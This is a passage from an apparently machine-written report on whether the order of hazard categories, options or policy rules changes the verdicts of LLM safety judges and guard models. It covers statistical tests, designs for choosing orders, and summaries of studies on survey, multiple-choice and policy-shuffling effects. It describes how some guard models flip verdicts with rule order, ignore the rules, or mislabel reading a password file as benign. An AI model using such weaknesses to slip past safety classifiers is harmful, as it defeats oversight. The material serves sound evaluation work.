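By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 one time in 20 and reach 30 less than once in ten million experiments. With fewer than about 25 flips, an exact calculation using coin-toss probabilities is safer. The test doesn't need a rerun baseline, because rerunning an identical prompt should not shift verdicts in one particular direction. It does require running both orders under the same conditions, because a model update between them could also make verdicts stricter.

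If 60 texts had moved each way, McNemar's statistic would be zero and the judge would flag 300 texts under each order. A dashboard that tracks only the flagged share would show no change, but 120 texts would get a different verdict and the excess flip rate would still be 7 points. Opposite effects can cancel when, for example, reversing the list makes a judge stricter about privacy and more lenient about violence. Counting flips separately for each kind of harm can reveal these effects.

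A small shift in the flagged share can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, a company might release a chatbot only if a judge flags fewer than 2% of 10,000 test replies. If the judge flags 190 replies under one list order and 210 under another, the order determines whether the company releases the chatbot, even though the shift is only 0.2 percentage points.

### Choosing the orders

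Comparing a list with its reverse is the test that takes the least compute, but it can miss some effects. Categories near the middle hardly move, so a judge that gave them too little weight because of their position would do so in both orders.

Twelve categories have 479,001,600 possible orders, but a balanced rotation uses only 12. Each new order moves the first category to the end of the list, so after 12 orders every category has appeared once in every position. Researchers can then separate the effect of a position from the effect of the category in it.

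Rotation has a weakness, which is that it keeps neighbours together. A statistics lesson, Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, compares rotations with a different set of orders, called a Williams design. Here are both for the guitar example, where A is Violence, B is Harassment, C is Privacy and D is Property crime:

| Rotations | Williams design |
|---|---|
| A B C D | A B C D |
| B C D A | B D A C |
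| C D A B | C A D B |
| D A B C | D C B A |

In the rotations, Privacy comes directly after Harassment in three orders and first in the fourth. If answering "yes" to Harassment makes a "yes" to Privacy more likely, the results from those three orders contain that carryover, and no order puts Privacy directly after Violence or Property crime for comparison. In the Williams design, Privacy comes first once and directly after each of the other categories once.

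Adding reversed rotations helps only partly. For five score levels, Xu and colleagues used five rotations of the original list and five of its reverse. Each level appears exactly twice in each position, but the only levels it ever follows are the same two.

The statistician E. J. Williams published the better design in 1949. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* shows that an even number of items needs one order per item, and an odd number needs two per item. Twelve categories therefore need 12 orders, the same number as plain rotation. *Counterbalancing for immediate sequential effects*, from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, gives a simple way to construct them. For 12 categories, the first order is 1, 2, 12, 3, 11, 4, 10, 5, 9, 6, 8, 7. Each later order adds one to every number, with 12 becoming 1. For an odd number of items, researchers also include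 the reverse of every order.

Williams designs balance only which category immediately precedes which. Penn State notes that carryover from further back is usually negligible if carryover from the immediate predecessor is negligible. But these designs come from experiments in which a treatment, such as a drug, can wear off before the next one. A language model's earlier answers stay in its input, so an answer from ten categories ago could still have an effect. A Williams design offers some protection because it contains the reverse of every order, so for any two categories, each comes before the other in exactly half of the orders. In the 12 rotations, by contrast, the first category comes before the second in 11.

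### Tests for more than two orders

With a dozen orders, the right test for a pattern depends on the kind of answer. For safe-or-unsafe verdicts, Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two orders, tests whether some orders lead to more unsafe verdicts than others.

When a judge picks one item from a list, such as the best-fitting category or score level, a chi-square test can detect position bias. Suppose a judge names one category for each of 250 texts under four balanced orders, making 1,000 answers. Without position bias, it should choose each position about 250 times. If the real counts are 310, 240, 230 and 220, the statistic adds up the squared differences from 250 and divides by 250:

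χ² = (60² + 10² + 20² + 30²) / 250 = 20.

The statistic would exceed 7.81 by chance only one time in 20, so this result is good evidence of an advantage for the first position. The test assumes that all 1,000 answers are independent, but the judge saw each text four times. This makes the test conservative here, because a perfectly consistent judge would choose each position exactly 250 times.

The chi-square statistic grows with the number of answers, so it can't show how strong the bias is. With the same percentages and 10,000 answers, it would be 200. Cramér's V corrects for this. With N answers and n positions,

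V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1))),

which is 0.08 in both cases. V runs from 0, for equal use of every position, to 1, when the judge always picks the same position. A large study can find overwhelming evidence of a bias that is too small to matter.

Rubric scores need another method because the judge scores every criterion instead of choosing one item. For a single criterion, such as coherence, the Friedman test ranks the scores each text received when that criterion was in different positions in the rubric. It then checks whether some positions tend to get higher ranks across all the texts. Because the test compares each text only with itself, differences in quality between texts don't obscure the effect of position.

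A logit model estimates several influences at once. Xu and colleagues give each score level a total strength,

u = γ + β + α,

where γ is how well the level fits the particular text, β is the judge's general tendency to give that score, and α is the effect of its position. The probability of choosing a level is proportional to eᵘ. If α is 0.4 higher for the first position than for the last, moving a level from last to first multiplies its odds against any other option that stays in place by e⁰·⁴, or about 1.5. To test for position bias, researchers check whether the model fits significantly worse when every α is set to zero. They can also add a term for the previous item, which would measure carryover if the orders vary enough.

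Some studies report the gap between the best and worst positions. Chance alone makes this gap larger than zero, because the highest of several varying numbers is always above the lowest. Suppose a judge flags 30% of texts whatever the order, and researchers test 12 orders on 12 separate groups of 1,000 texts. The gap between the highest and lowest flagged shares would average nearly 5 points. Using the same 1,000 texts for every order would reduce it to about 1.6 points, assuming that 5% of verdicts flip on a rerun. Researchers can measure how large a gap chance produces by running a single order 12 times. Xu and colleagues report Friedman tests alongside their gaps, which helps guard against mistaking chance variation for an order effect.

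Testing many categories separately creates a similar problem. With 24 categories and the usual one-in-20 cut-off, about one will seem to have an order effect even if none does.

### What human labels add

These methods measure whether a judge is consistent, not whether it is right. A judge that calls every text safe has a flip rate of zero under any order. Reruns can't reveal a steady position bias, because the bias is the same in each run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) therefore treats chance instability and systematic bias as separate parts of reliability.

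Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability (0.992) but also the worst position bias. Across pairs shown in both orders, it chose one position about 69% of the time, 19 points more than the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On the harder set of questions, its agreement with the correct labels was 0.289 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar pattern in essay grading, where judges repeat their scores reliably but are too harsh or too lenient in their own particular ways. Averaging more runs of such a judge reduces chance variation but does not remove its bias.

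Human labels can show which order gives better verdicts. Suppose that in the 1,000-text example, reviewers agree with the reversed list's verdicts on 80 of the 120 flipped texts and with the original list's verdicts on the other 40. The reversed list is then more accurate by 4 percentage points. If reviewers agreed with each list on 60 of the flipped texts, the two orders would be equally accurate even though their verdicts differ on 120 texts.

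Removing an order effect doesn't guarantee better verdicts, because a judge can be consistently wrong for other reasons. Xu and colleagues found that evening out position bias improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges whose bias was strong. Human labels are also imperfect, since the hate-speech annotators in Kern and colleagues' experiment gave different labels depending on the layout and order of the questions. Labels for testing a judge should therefore come from people who saw the categories in varied orders, so that the judge can't score well by sharing the annotators' order effect.

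## Do language models show order effects in surveys, multiple-choice questions and comparisons?

Most language models change some of their answers when the options in a survey question or knowledge test are reordered, and a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. The effects range from negligible to very large, and their direction varies between models and sometimes between two prompts for the same model. The evidence comes from studies of opinion surveys, multiple-choice tests, sorting tasks and comparisons of two answers. None of these studies used a hazard list, so they provide only indirect evidence about moderation.

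### Reversed options in opinion surveys

Researchers give language models questionnaires written for people, sometimes as a cheap substitute for human respondents. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) tested nine models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They wrote 12 versions of each question, including one with the answer options reversed, and asked each model every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

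All nine models showed recency, choosing the option that originally came first more often when it came last. The increase ranged from 5% to more than 2,000%. The largest increase was for Llama-3.1-8B, which can't have chosen the option more than about 70 times at first, because each model gave at most 1,550 answers per version. Kang reports that a later version of the study covered 18 models and 334,800 interviews, and that almost all of the models showed recency.

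Rupprecht and colleagues had expected primacy, which people tend to show when they read a list, but the models showed recency, more like people who hear the options read aloud. The resemblance may be superficial, because the usual explanation for recency in people depends on hearing the options one at a time, while a model receives the whole prompt at once.

For 69% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution after the options were reversed. The figure was 68% for Mistral-7B, 50% for Llama-3.3-70B and zero for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B. This measure can overstate order effects in models whose answers vary anyway, since 25 new answers to an identical question would seldom split in exactly the same proportions. The smaller models did vary more when the prompt stayed the same, so some of their apparent sensitivity to order is probably chance. When Rupprecht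 and colleagues also paraphrased the question, Gemini's figure fell from 69% to 24%.

A small model's answers can shift towards later options by almost a whole step on a five-point scale. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale in half of its prompts to versions of Phi-3-mini and converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1. The average answer moved about 0.20 towards whichever options came later. Neighbouring answers on a five-point scale are 0.25 apart after this conversion.

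*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian attitudes in language models, reversed the options and compared each model's average score under the two orders. The correlation across models was 0.93 when models had to pick a listed option and 0.73 when they could answer freely. It concluded that order did not significantly affect its results. This may hold for ranking models, but a correlation would stay at 1 even if reversal raised every model's score by the same amount. That rise would matter to a company that uses one model with a fixed cut-off.

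Training seems to affect the size and direction of the effect. A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model, such as a chatbot, has also been trained to follow instructions. Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, tested eight models in both forms on 1,235 opinion questions, each with six orders of its options and five rewordings of its scale. The base models showed primacy, the opposite of what Rupprecht and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models. Some base models reversed their opinion when only the presentation of the scale changed. Instruction tuning cut the variation in answers by about half.

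### One answer after another

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how much one answer affects the next in 22 models. Armstrong wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects. For chess, the questions included whether it is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. In the main version of the experiment, the model was prompted to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

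Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, once as "yes" and once as "no", and then measured the probability p of a "yes" to the second question. The comparison uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when p is 0.5 and keep growing as p approaches 1:

coupling = log-odds of "yes" after a first "yes" − log-odds of "yes" after a first "no".

The two conversations differ only in one token, the first answer, so any difference in the second answer must come from that token. The subtraction removes any effect the first question has regardless of its answer, such as the effect of bringing a topic into the prompt. The coupling therefore measures only one of the two kinds of influence that Schuman and Presser distinguished in people.

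A first "yes" made a later "yes" more likely for some pairs and less likely for others, much as Gallup's polls showed both consistency and contrast effects. The balance depended on the model. Armstrong also added a fixed amount of the internal signal that distinguishes a first "yes" from a first "no". This pushed the second answer the opposite way for 0% to 21% of questions in three base models, and for 14% to 49% in their instruction-tuned versions. One model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was far outside these ranges at 96%, and changing only its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the signal's effect.

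### When the answers are nearly certain

Kang tested the QQ equality on the same unusual model. Under this equality, which human surveys satisfy closely, the chance of giving different answers to two yes-or-no questions is the same in both orders. Kang used 18 pairs of questions: ten from real surveys, including the Clinton and Gore poll, three copies with other names, and five new pairs. For each pair, Kang recorded the model's probabilities for the first answer, wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second. Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated the equality.

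These counts mean little, because the model was almost always nearly certain of its answer. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements, and 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. For eight pairs, Kang was also able to tell the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey. Seven of those eight were saturated too.

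Saturation undermines the common practice, in survey research with language models, of reading a model's token probabilities as population shares. Among Americans, 68% trusted Gore and 32% did not, and an earlier question can sway some people and leave others unmoved. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.999 is more like one person who would give the same answer 999 times in 1,000. Drawing more answers from it doesn't create a varied population. Kang suggests combining several personas or models if a study needs respondents who differ. The instruction may also have contributed to the saturation, since an average respondent in a country where 68% say yes would arguably say yes every time.

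In a saturated model like this, moderate order effects barely change the percentages, while large ones appear as complete reversals. Suppose that reversing two questions lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1. A probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.997. A drop of 14 in log-odds would take 0.999 to about 0.001. Armstrong's log-odds avoid much of this problem because a shift of 1 counts the same whatever the starting probability.

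The QQ equality is also a crude test when a model's answers are nearly certain. The probability that its two answers match is then close to 0 or 1 in each order, so the difference between the orders tends towards −1, 0 or 1. One of Kang's question pairs satisfied the equality perfectly despite a strong order effect. In one order, the model answered yes to both questions with probability 0.39 and no to both with probability 0.61. In the other order, it answered no to both with near certainty. The equality held because it compares only the total probability of mixed answers, which was almost zero in both orders.

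The Clinton and Gore pair was even less stable. The model answered with the letters A and B, and Kang ran every such pair twice, swapping what the letters meant. With one assignment, mixed answers were 56 percentage points less likely when Clinton came first than when Gore did, and with the other they were 92 points more likely. The average is a difference of 18 points, which describes neither result. Among Gallup's respondents, the difference between the orders was 0.3 points. Swapping the letters changed whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs that used them.

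### Letters and positions in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests have correct answers, so they can show whether option order reduces a model's accuracy as well as its consistency. The options also have labels, usually the letters A to D, and early studies disagreed about whether models respond to an option's position or its letter. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, summarises the dispute. Zheng and colleagues (2024) varied the letters independently of the positions and concluded that the letters mattered more. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) found that reordering options could lower performance by 13% to 75%. Other work found that models favoured later options, and one study of 43 models found a preference for "A" that persisted when the options were in random order.

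A study can get the direction of an order effect wrong, as this invented example shows. A model has to choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its knowledge gives Canberra log-odds of 1.0. The letter A adds 0.6 to an option and the letter B subtracts 0.6, while first place subtracts 0.2 and second place adds 0.2.

| Options in the order shown | Log-odds of choosing Canberra |
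|---|---|
| A. Canberra, B. Sydney | 1.4 |
| A. Sydney, B. Canberra | 0.6 |
| B. Canberra, A. Sydney | 0.2 |
| B. Sydney, A. Canberra | 1.8 |

The model has a weak recency bias, concealed by a stronger bias towards the letter A. Comparing the first row with the last shows the recency, because Canberra has the letter A in both and does better in second place. An ordinary shuffle compares the first two rows, where Canberra's letter changes from A to B as it moves from first place to second. Canberra does better in first place in that comparison, which looks like primacy, because the bias towards A outweighs the recency. A drawback of the last two rows is that their lists start with B, which is unusual and could itself confuse a model.

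The survey experiments don't always separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label. Kang's prompts always defined A on the first line and B on the second, so swapping the letters also swapped the order of the options. Rupprecht and colleagues print an example in which each option keeps its number when the list is reversed, which isolates the effect of position. Elsewhere, they describe numbers that stay in place while the options move, which would mix the effect of position with a preference for high or low numbers.

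Researchers have also tested what the option letters contribute by removing them. Hanna and Feng (2026) report in *A, B, C, or Stable?* that Zheng and colleagues found this reduced the bias but usually lowered accuracy. Kandlinger and colleagues found that when options were in random order, instruction-tuned models gave more consistent opinions without labels, probably because they didn't have to match labels to options. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so this result can't show whether accuracy suffered.

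### How many answers change

Hanna and Feng measured how often option order changes the answers of four somewhat newer models. They used 1,140 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, and 1,172 school science questions from ARC-Challenge. They tested each question with every rotation of its options, at temperature 0.

| Model | MMLU: correct | MMLU: answer changed | ARC: correct | ARC: answer changed |
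|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

"Changed" here means the answers were not the same in all the rotations, usually four, so these figures are higher than a flip rate between two orders. With four rotations, three of the six possible pairs disagree if one answer differs from the rest, and all six disagree if all four answers differ. The average flip rate between two orders is therefore between half the figure in the table and the full figure, or roughly 10% to 20% for GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, and some of that is chance.

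All four models changed fewer answers on the easier test. This fits the idea that order matters most when a model is unsure, but answers to easier questions would also vary less by chance.

A model can change its answers often when the options are reordered without favouring a particular position. Hanna and Feng also measured the standard deviation of a model's success rates across the four positions of the correct answer, which is lower when success depends less on position. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, this figure fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the share of answers that changed with the order fell only from 54.7% to 53.3%.

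What looks like position bias can also come from the content of the options. In 41 of the MMLU questions, the correct answer is an option like "all of the above", and in 37 of those it is option D. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini score each option without seeing the others, so order could not affect the scores. Its accuracy was still low on questions whose answer was D, at 77.4%, but rose to 82.6% when they left out options of this kind. Like Llama Guard's Criminal Planning category, such options also change meaning when they are moved.

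Sorting a text into one category from a list is closer to what a hazard judge does. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reordered the labels for two decision models, Jev and Laya, on three datasets of questions and requests to voice assistants and similar systems. Laya's label changed in 62% to 77% of comparisons, and Jev's in 6% to 20%. Repeating identical requests changed one label in 60 on one dataset and none on the other two, which suggests that order caused most of the changes. With only 30 texts per dataset, the test establishes that Laya is very sensitive to label order but doesn't give a precise rate for Jev.

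*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) examined which labels replaced each other when the options were reordered. It ranked the options by querying the model about each one alone, so that order could not affect the ranking, and then compared the model's answers under two orders of the full list. Most changes were between options near the top of the ranking. Changes were more common when the model was less certain and when the list was longer.

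Option-order bias varies greatly in size as well as direction, although *GYROval* treats its size as well established and only its direction as disputed. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models give way to a user's opinion, checked for order effects in 90 combinations of model and task and found clear ones in only 20. Most of those came from one model, gpt-5-mini. It favoured the first option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its answer openly, and the last by up to 23.3 points when it had to say yes or no. The bias came from the combination of model and format, so it would be wrong to call gpt-5-mini either a primacy model or a recency model.

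### Swapping two answers

Developers often compare chatbots by giving a judge two answers to the same question and asking which is better. The swap test presents each pair twice, with the answers in opposite places. If the judge has to pick a winner, the same answer can win both times, the first place can win both times, or the second place can win both times. Let f be the share of pairs in which the first place wins twice and s the share in which the second place does. Then

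flip rate = f + s, and share of all choices that go to the first place = (1 + f − s) / 2.

With f at 30% and s at 10%, the flip rate is 40%, and the first place gets 60% of the choices. A judge that chose at random would have f and s both at 25%, so its flip rate would be higher, at 50%, even though it had no position bias. A swap test therefore needs both the flip rate and the first-place share, as well as a rerun baseline.

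The second formula also links a reported bias to individual verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. So f and s must differ by 38 percentage points, which means the winner depended on the order in at least 38% of the pairs. Little of this can be chance, because the model's reruns rarely disagreed.

A flip matters more when people clearly prefer one answer, because the judge must then have been wrong in one of the two orders. If the answers are equally good, either verdict is acceptable, and letting order decide is no worse than choosing at random. A flip rate for pairs with a clear winner is therefore more informative than one for all pairs. The usual labels "Answer A" and "Answer B" normally stay in place when the answers are swapped, so here too a swap can't separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position.

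### Comparison with people and with hazard lists

Models and people are most similar in the conditions under which order matters. Order affects people more when they find a question hard, and it tends to affect models more when the model is smaller, the test is harder or the list of options is longer. The causes may still differ, since people seem to be saving effort and none of these experiments shows that models do the same.

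The direction of the effect is harder to generalize from people to models. Survey researchers can reasonably guess it from whether people read or hear the options. Tests on models have found primacy in base models, recency in most instruction-tuned ones, and both in gpt-5-mini. Effect sizes are also difficult to compare, because human surveys report net shifts in a group's percentages, while tests on models often count every answer that changes.

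Hazard lists differ from all of these tasks in ways that could make order matter less or more. Options in a survey or multiple-choice question compete with each other, whereas several hazard categories can apply at once. If order leads a judge to name Privacy instead of Harassment for the message about the guitar, the verdict is still "unsafe". The sorting experiments suggest that order could easily affect which of several overlapping categories a judge names, but they provide little evidence about its effect on the choice between "safe" and "unsafe". Order could matter more because a hazard list is often longer than a set of survey options, and each category may come with a paragraph of definitions. Many guard models have also been trained on one particular taxonomy, which could make them insensitive to its order or dependent on the order they learned.

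## Does the order of hazard categories change a safety verdict?

Reordering the rules in a safety policy changes some judges' verdicts, but few published experiments seem to have tested this directly. The most detailed one covers four small models and has no repeat runs with the same order, so chance may explain some of the changes. Other studies reorder something similar to a hazard list, such as the labels for an agent's actions, the exceptions to a rule or the two possible verdicts. Several also change the wording at the same time. The strongest current models seem almost untested.

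### Shuffling the rules of a policy

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, had four models judge texts from GuardSet-X, a dataset of texts paired with written safety policies. Two were versions of the general-purpose Qwen3-4B, one of which reasons before it answers. The other two were the guard models GuardReasoner-3B, which also writes out its reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply user-written rules. Each model judged the texts with the rules in their original order, in reverse and in a random order.

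| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

Consistency here seems to mean the share of texts that got the same verdict in every order. If so, between 11% and 34% of texts changed verdict at least once. The average flip rate between two orders is two-thirds of that share, because when a text's verdict changes across three orders, one verdict differs from the other two, and so two of the three pairs disagree. That gives flip rates of about 7% for the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, 9% for DynaGuard-8B, 14% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 23% for GuardReasoner-3B. The caption of the results table describes three altered orders instead of two, which would make these rates slightly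 lower.

Li and colleagues also report large standard deviations for consistency, from 31 to 47 points, and interpret them as a sign that many verdicts flip arbitrarily. These figures add no evidence. When each text counts as either consistent or not, the standard deviation depends only on the consistent share p:

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)).

For Qwen3-4B, √(0.7964 × 0.2036) is 0.4027, and the reported figure is 40.27 points. The other three match as well.

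The missing rerun baseline is a more serious problem. At temperature 0, Weng and colleagues measured baselines from 0.7% to 6.8% for other judges. If the thinking version of Qwen3-4B has a baseline near the top of that range, chance could account for almost all of its flips. GuardReasoner-3B's 23% is harder to attribute to chance, although judges that write out their reasoning can also have high baselines.

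The accuracy figures are better evidence, because random changes would be as likely to raise accuracy as to lower it. DynaGuard-8B lost 7.4 points of accuracy under shuffling, and at most 13.3% of its verdicts can have changed in any one shuffled order. The 7.4-point drop is the share of verdicts that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. Since those two shares add up to at most 13.3%, at least 78% of the changes made a correct verdict wrong. Even with only 200 test texts, the split would be about 21 to 6, which chance would produce less than once in 100 experiments. Order therefore very probably affects DynaGuard-8B's verdicts.

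But shuffling doesn't always make a judge worse. GuardReasoner-3B gained 6.4 points, almost as much as DynaGuard-8B lost, so the original order seems to have helped DynaGuard-8B and hurt GuardReasoner-3B. One version of Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points and the other gained 0.4, changes small enough that they could plausibly be due to chance.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps, because the thinking version of Qwen3-4B was more consistent than the ordinary one. But GuardReasoner-3B also reasons, and it was the least consistent of the four models. It differs from Qwen3-4B in size and training, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of reasoning, but its result does show that writing out reasons doesn't guarantee stable verdicts.

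The averages in the table also don't show what causes the effect. A rule might lose influence when it moves towards the end of the list, or it might be easier to apply next to related rules. Accuracy doesn't show whether shuffling made DynaGuard-8B stricter or more lenient, either. Answering these questions would require a balanced rotation of the rules, with results for each position and separate counts of verdict flips in each direction.

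### Whether the verdict depends on the rules

A judge that ignored its policy would give the same verdicts whatever order the rules were in. Stable verdicts are therefore useful only if the judge also responds to changes in the policy's content. To test for this, Li and colleagues deleted rules instead of reordering them, using Qwen3-4B, its thinking version and DynaGuard-8B as judges.

Deleting the whole policy made the models call almost everything safe, and their accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points. Li and colleagues then deleted only the rules that an unsafe text violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" for 64% of these texts, its thinking version for 82%, and DynaGuard-8B for only 36%.

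DynaGuard-8B thus often needs some list of rules to call a text unsafe, but the list doesn't always have to include the rule that makes the text unsafe. The presence of rules may make the model stricter in general. Some of the remaining rules may also have covered the text, which would make "unsafe" a defensible verdict. Hazard categories overlap often enough for this to be a real concern.

Li and colleagues built a guard model, LPG-4B, to fix these problems. They trained it to output the number of each violated rule and gave it a different policy list with every training example. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) later tested it independently in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. The model correctly identified the violated rule's position in 91% to 95% of cases, including when the list was shuffled. But deleting that rule changed only 44.5% of 182 unsafe verdicts to safe.

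A guard model can evidently find a rule without basing its verdict on it. Sadhu and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a company must delete personal data within ninety days. A guard correctly flags a company that kept data for four hundred days, but it also flags the same case when the rule is removed or replaced with an unrelated one. Its verdict seems to depend only on the wording of the case. A guard like this could pass a test that shuffles the rules simply because it doesn't use them.

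Many public test sets would not reveal order effects, because the correct verdict is easy to guess without the policy. Sadhu and colleagues checked this with a simple model that counts the words in a case and never sees the rules, so their order can't affect its accuracy. On DynaBench, the test set published with DynaGuard, this model ranked a violating case above a compliant one about 98% of the time. A language-model judge that relies on the same clues would also look stable on DynaBench, even if reordering the rules changed its verdicts on cases where it needed them.

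An informative test of order therefore needs texts whose correct verdict depends on the policy. Sadhu and colleagues built a small benchmark that crosses two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. The fast guards they tested failed on it, while step-by-step reasoning succeeded. Shuffling the rules in such a benchmark would show whether order interferes with applying a rule, not just with recognising a suspicious text. The paper's abstract lists "permuting" the rule among the changes that left accuracy the same, but this may mean giving one case another case's rule rather than reordering a list.

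### Choosing one category from a list

Some systems choose a single label from a list of categories, and that label determines the verdict. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested a model that sorts AI agents' actions this way. The model labelled 23 of 24 actions correctly with the categories in their usual order, but only 18 when the order was reversed and the meanings were unchanged.

At least five of the 24 labels must have changed, which is a large share of a small sample. If exactly five changed, all from right to wrong, chance would produce a split that one-sided in one experiment out of 16. The result suggests an order effect but doesn't establish its size. Such errors can affect safety directly because one of the possible labels is benign. In another test, after an edit to the category names, the model labelled reading a password file as a benign workspace action.

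The same paper also arranged rules in a tree, with broad groups branching into narrower ones. Reversing the order of the branches under each parent changed none of 200 predictions. If the true flip rate were above about 1.5%, this would happen less than one time in 20. A tree may reduce order effects by leaving fewer options to compare at each step. But the 24 actions and the 200 predictions come from different tests, so the tree might not explain the difference.

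In an older experiment, *Harmful Suicide Content Detection*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had language models sort online posts into five categories: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless and unrelated to suicide. Their benchmark contains 452 posts labelled by medical experts. The results changed with the position of the correct category's description in the list. The models were better at detecting illegal and harmful posts when the categories ran from most to least harmful than when they were in random order.

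The harmfulness order may work better partly because of how the categories are defined. Park and colleagues define harmful content as less harmful than illegal content but still likely to cause suicide or self-harm. That comparison is easier to follow when the definition of illegal content comes first, and shuffling can put it later. This explanation wouldn't apply to an ordinary hazard list, where categories such as privacy and weapons have no natural order.

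The most dramatic claim comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research organisation. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that about a dozen models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed their classification of the same ambiguous item "nearly every time" the prompt template or the category order changed. Some models did so every time.

The essay gives too little detail to support a conclusion about order. The test changed the template and the order together, so the template could be responsible for most of the effect. The essay doesn't report the number of items, results for individual models or a rerun baseline. Order effects are also largest on ambiguous items. Elsewhere in the same set of tests, Padolsey reports a much smaller effect on averages, with judges' clarity scores falling by about 3.5% when they assessed clarity last.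 The project's code is public, so other researchers could rerun the category test and vary the template and the order separately.

### Moving clauses and exceptions

Weng and colleagues controlled for chance more carefully than any of these studies, but they always listed the hazard categories in the same order. Their policy lists six kinds of unsafe behaviour by an AI agent, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without permission. They varied the phrasing and arrangement of the text.

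Another language model rewrote the policy in several ways. One rewrite rearranged clauses or switched between active and passive voice, another replaced words with synonyms, and a third moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and what to do in doubtful cases. A fourth rewrite described safe behaviour before unsafe behaviour. Weng and colleagues don't count it as fully equivalent because this order can change how a doubtful case should be resolved.

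The table gives the excess flip rate for each rewrite, in percentage points.

| Judge | Clauses rearranged | Synonyms | Exceptions first | Safe behaviour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

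Moving exceptions to the front had the largest effect of the three rewrites that count as fully equivalent, on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.2 to 14.6 points. The synonyms column is a rough control, because replacing words doesn't change the order. Synonyms changed few of these two judges' verdicts, so the arrangement of the policy probably affects their verdicts separately from word choice.

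The rewrites change wording as well as order. In the paper's example, the original rule forbids sharing private information without verified authorization. The exception-first version says that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified authorization, and that sharing without it is a violation. This moves the exception, but it also lengthens the rule and adds an explicit permission. A judge might respond to the permission rather than the new position. A cleaner test would reorder whole sentences without changing their wording.

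One case shows how difficult it is to separate order effects from wording effects. An agent republished public-health material from a website, and human annotators labeled this safe. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated it safe in all three runs with the original policy and again with a passive-voice version. When the exception came first, its verdict changed to "unsafe" on the grounds that the agent had shared confidential information without authorization. But the verdict also changed to "unsafe" when only synonyms differed, this time on copyright grounds. Since wording alone could flip the verdict, the flip after moving the exception isn't clear evidence of an order effect.

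Putting safe behaviour first made GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash call more cases safe. This looks like a primacy effect, in which the standard that comes first has more influence. But the new wording could also have caused the shift, and may justify it, since a policy that begins by describing acceptable conduct arguably implies that the agent should get the benefit of the doubt.

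When Weng and colleagues collected the data again, the effect of rearranging clauses on Gemini 3 Flash fell from 10.4 points to 2.1. Companies can update a model without changing its name, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek-V3.2's sensitivity to exceptions replicated better, at 9.5 points in the new data, 7.2 points with another policy and 4.1 points on another set of agent records. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 6.4 points to 1.6 under the other policy, while GPT-5.4-mini rose from 2.7 to 6.4, so a judge that is stable with one policy may not be stable with another.

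### A larger judge and a combined score

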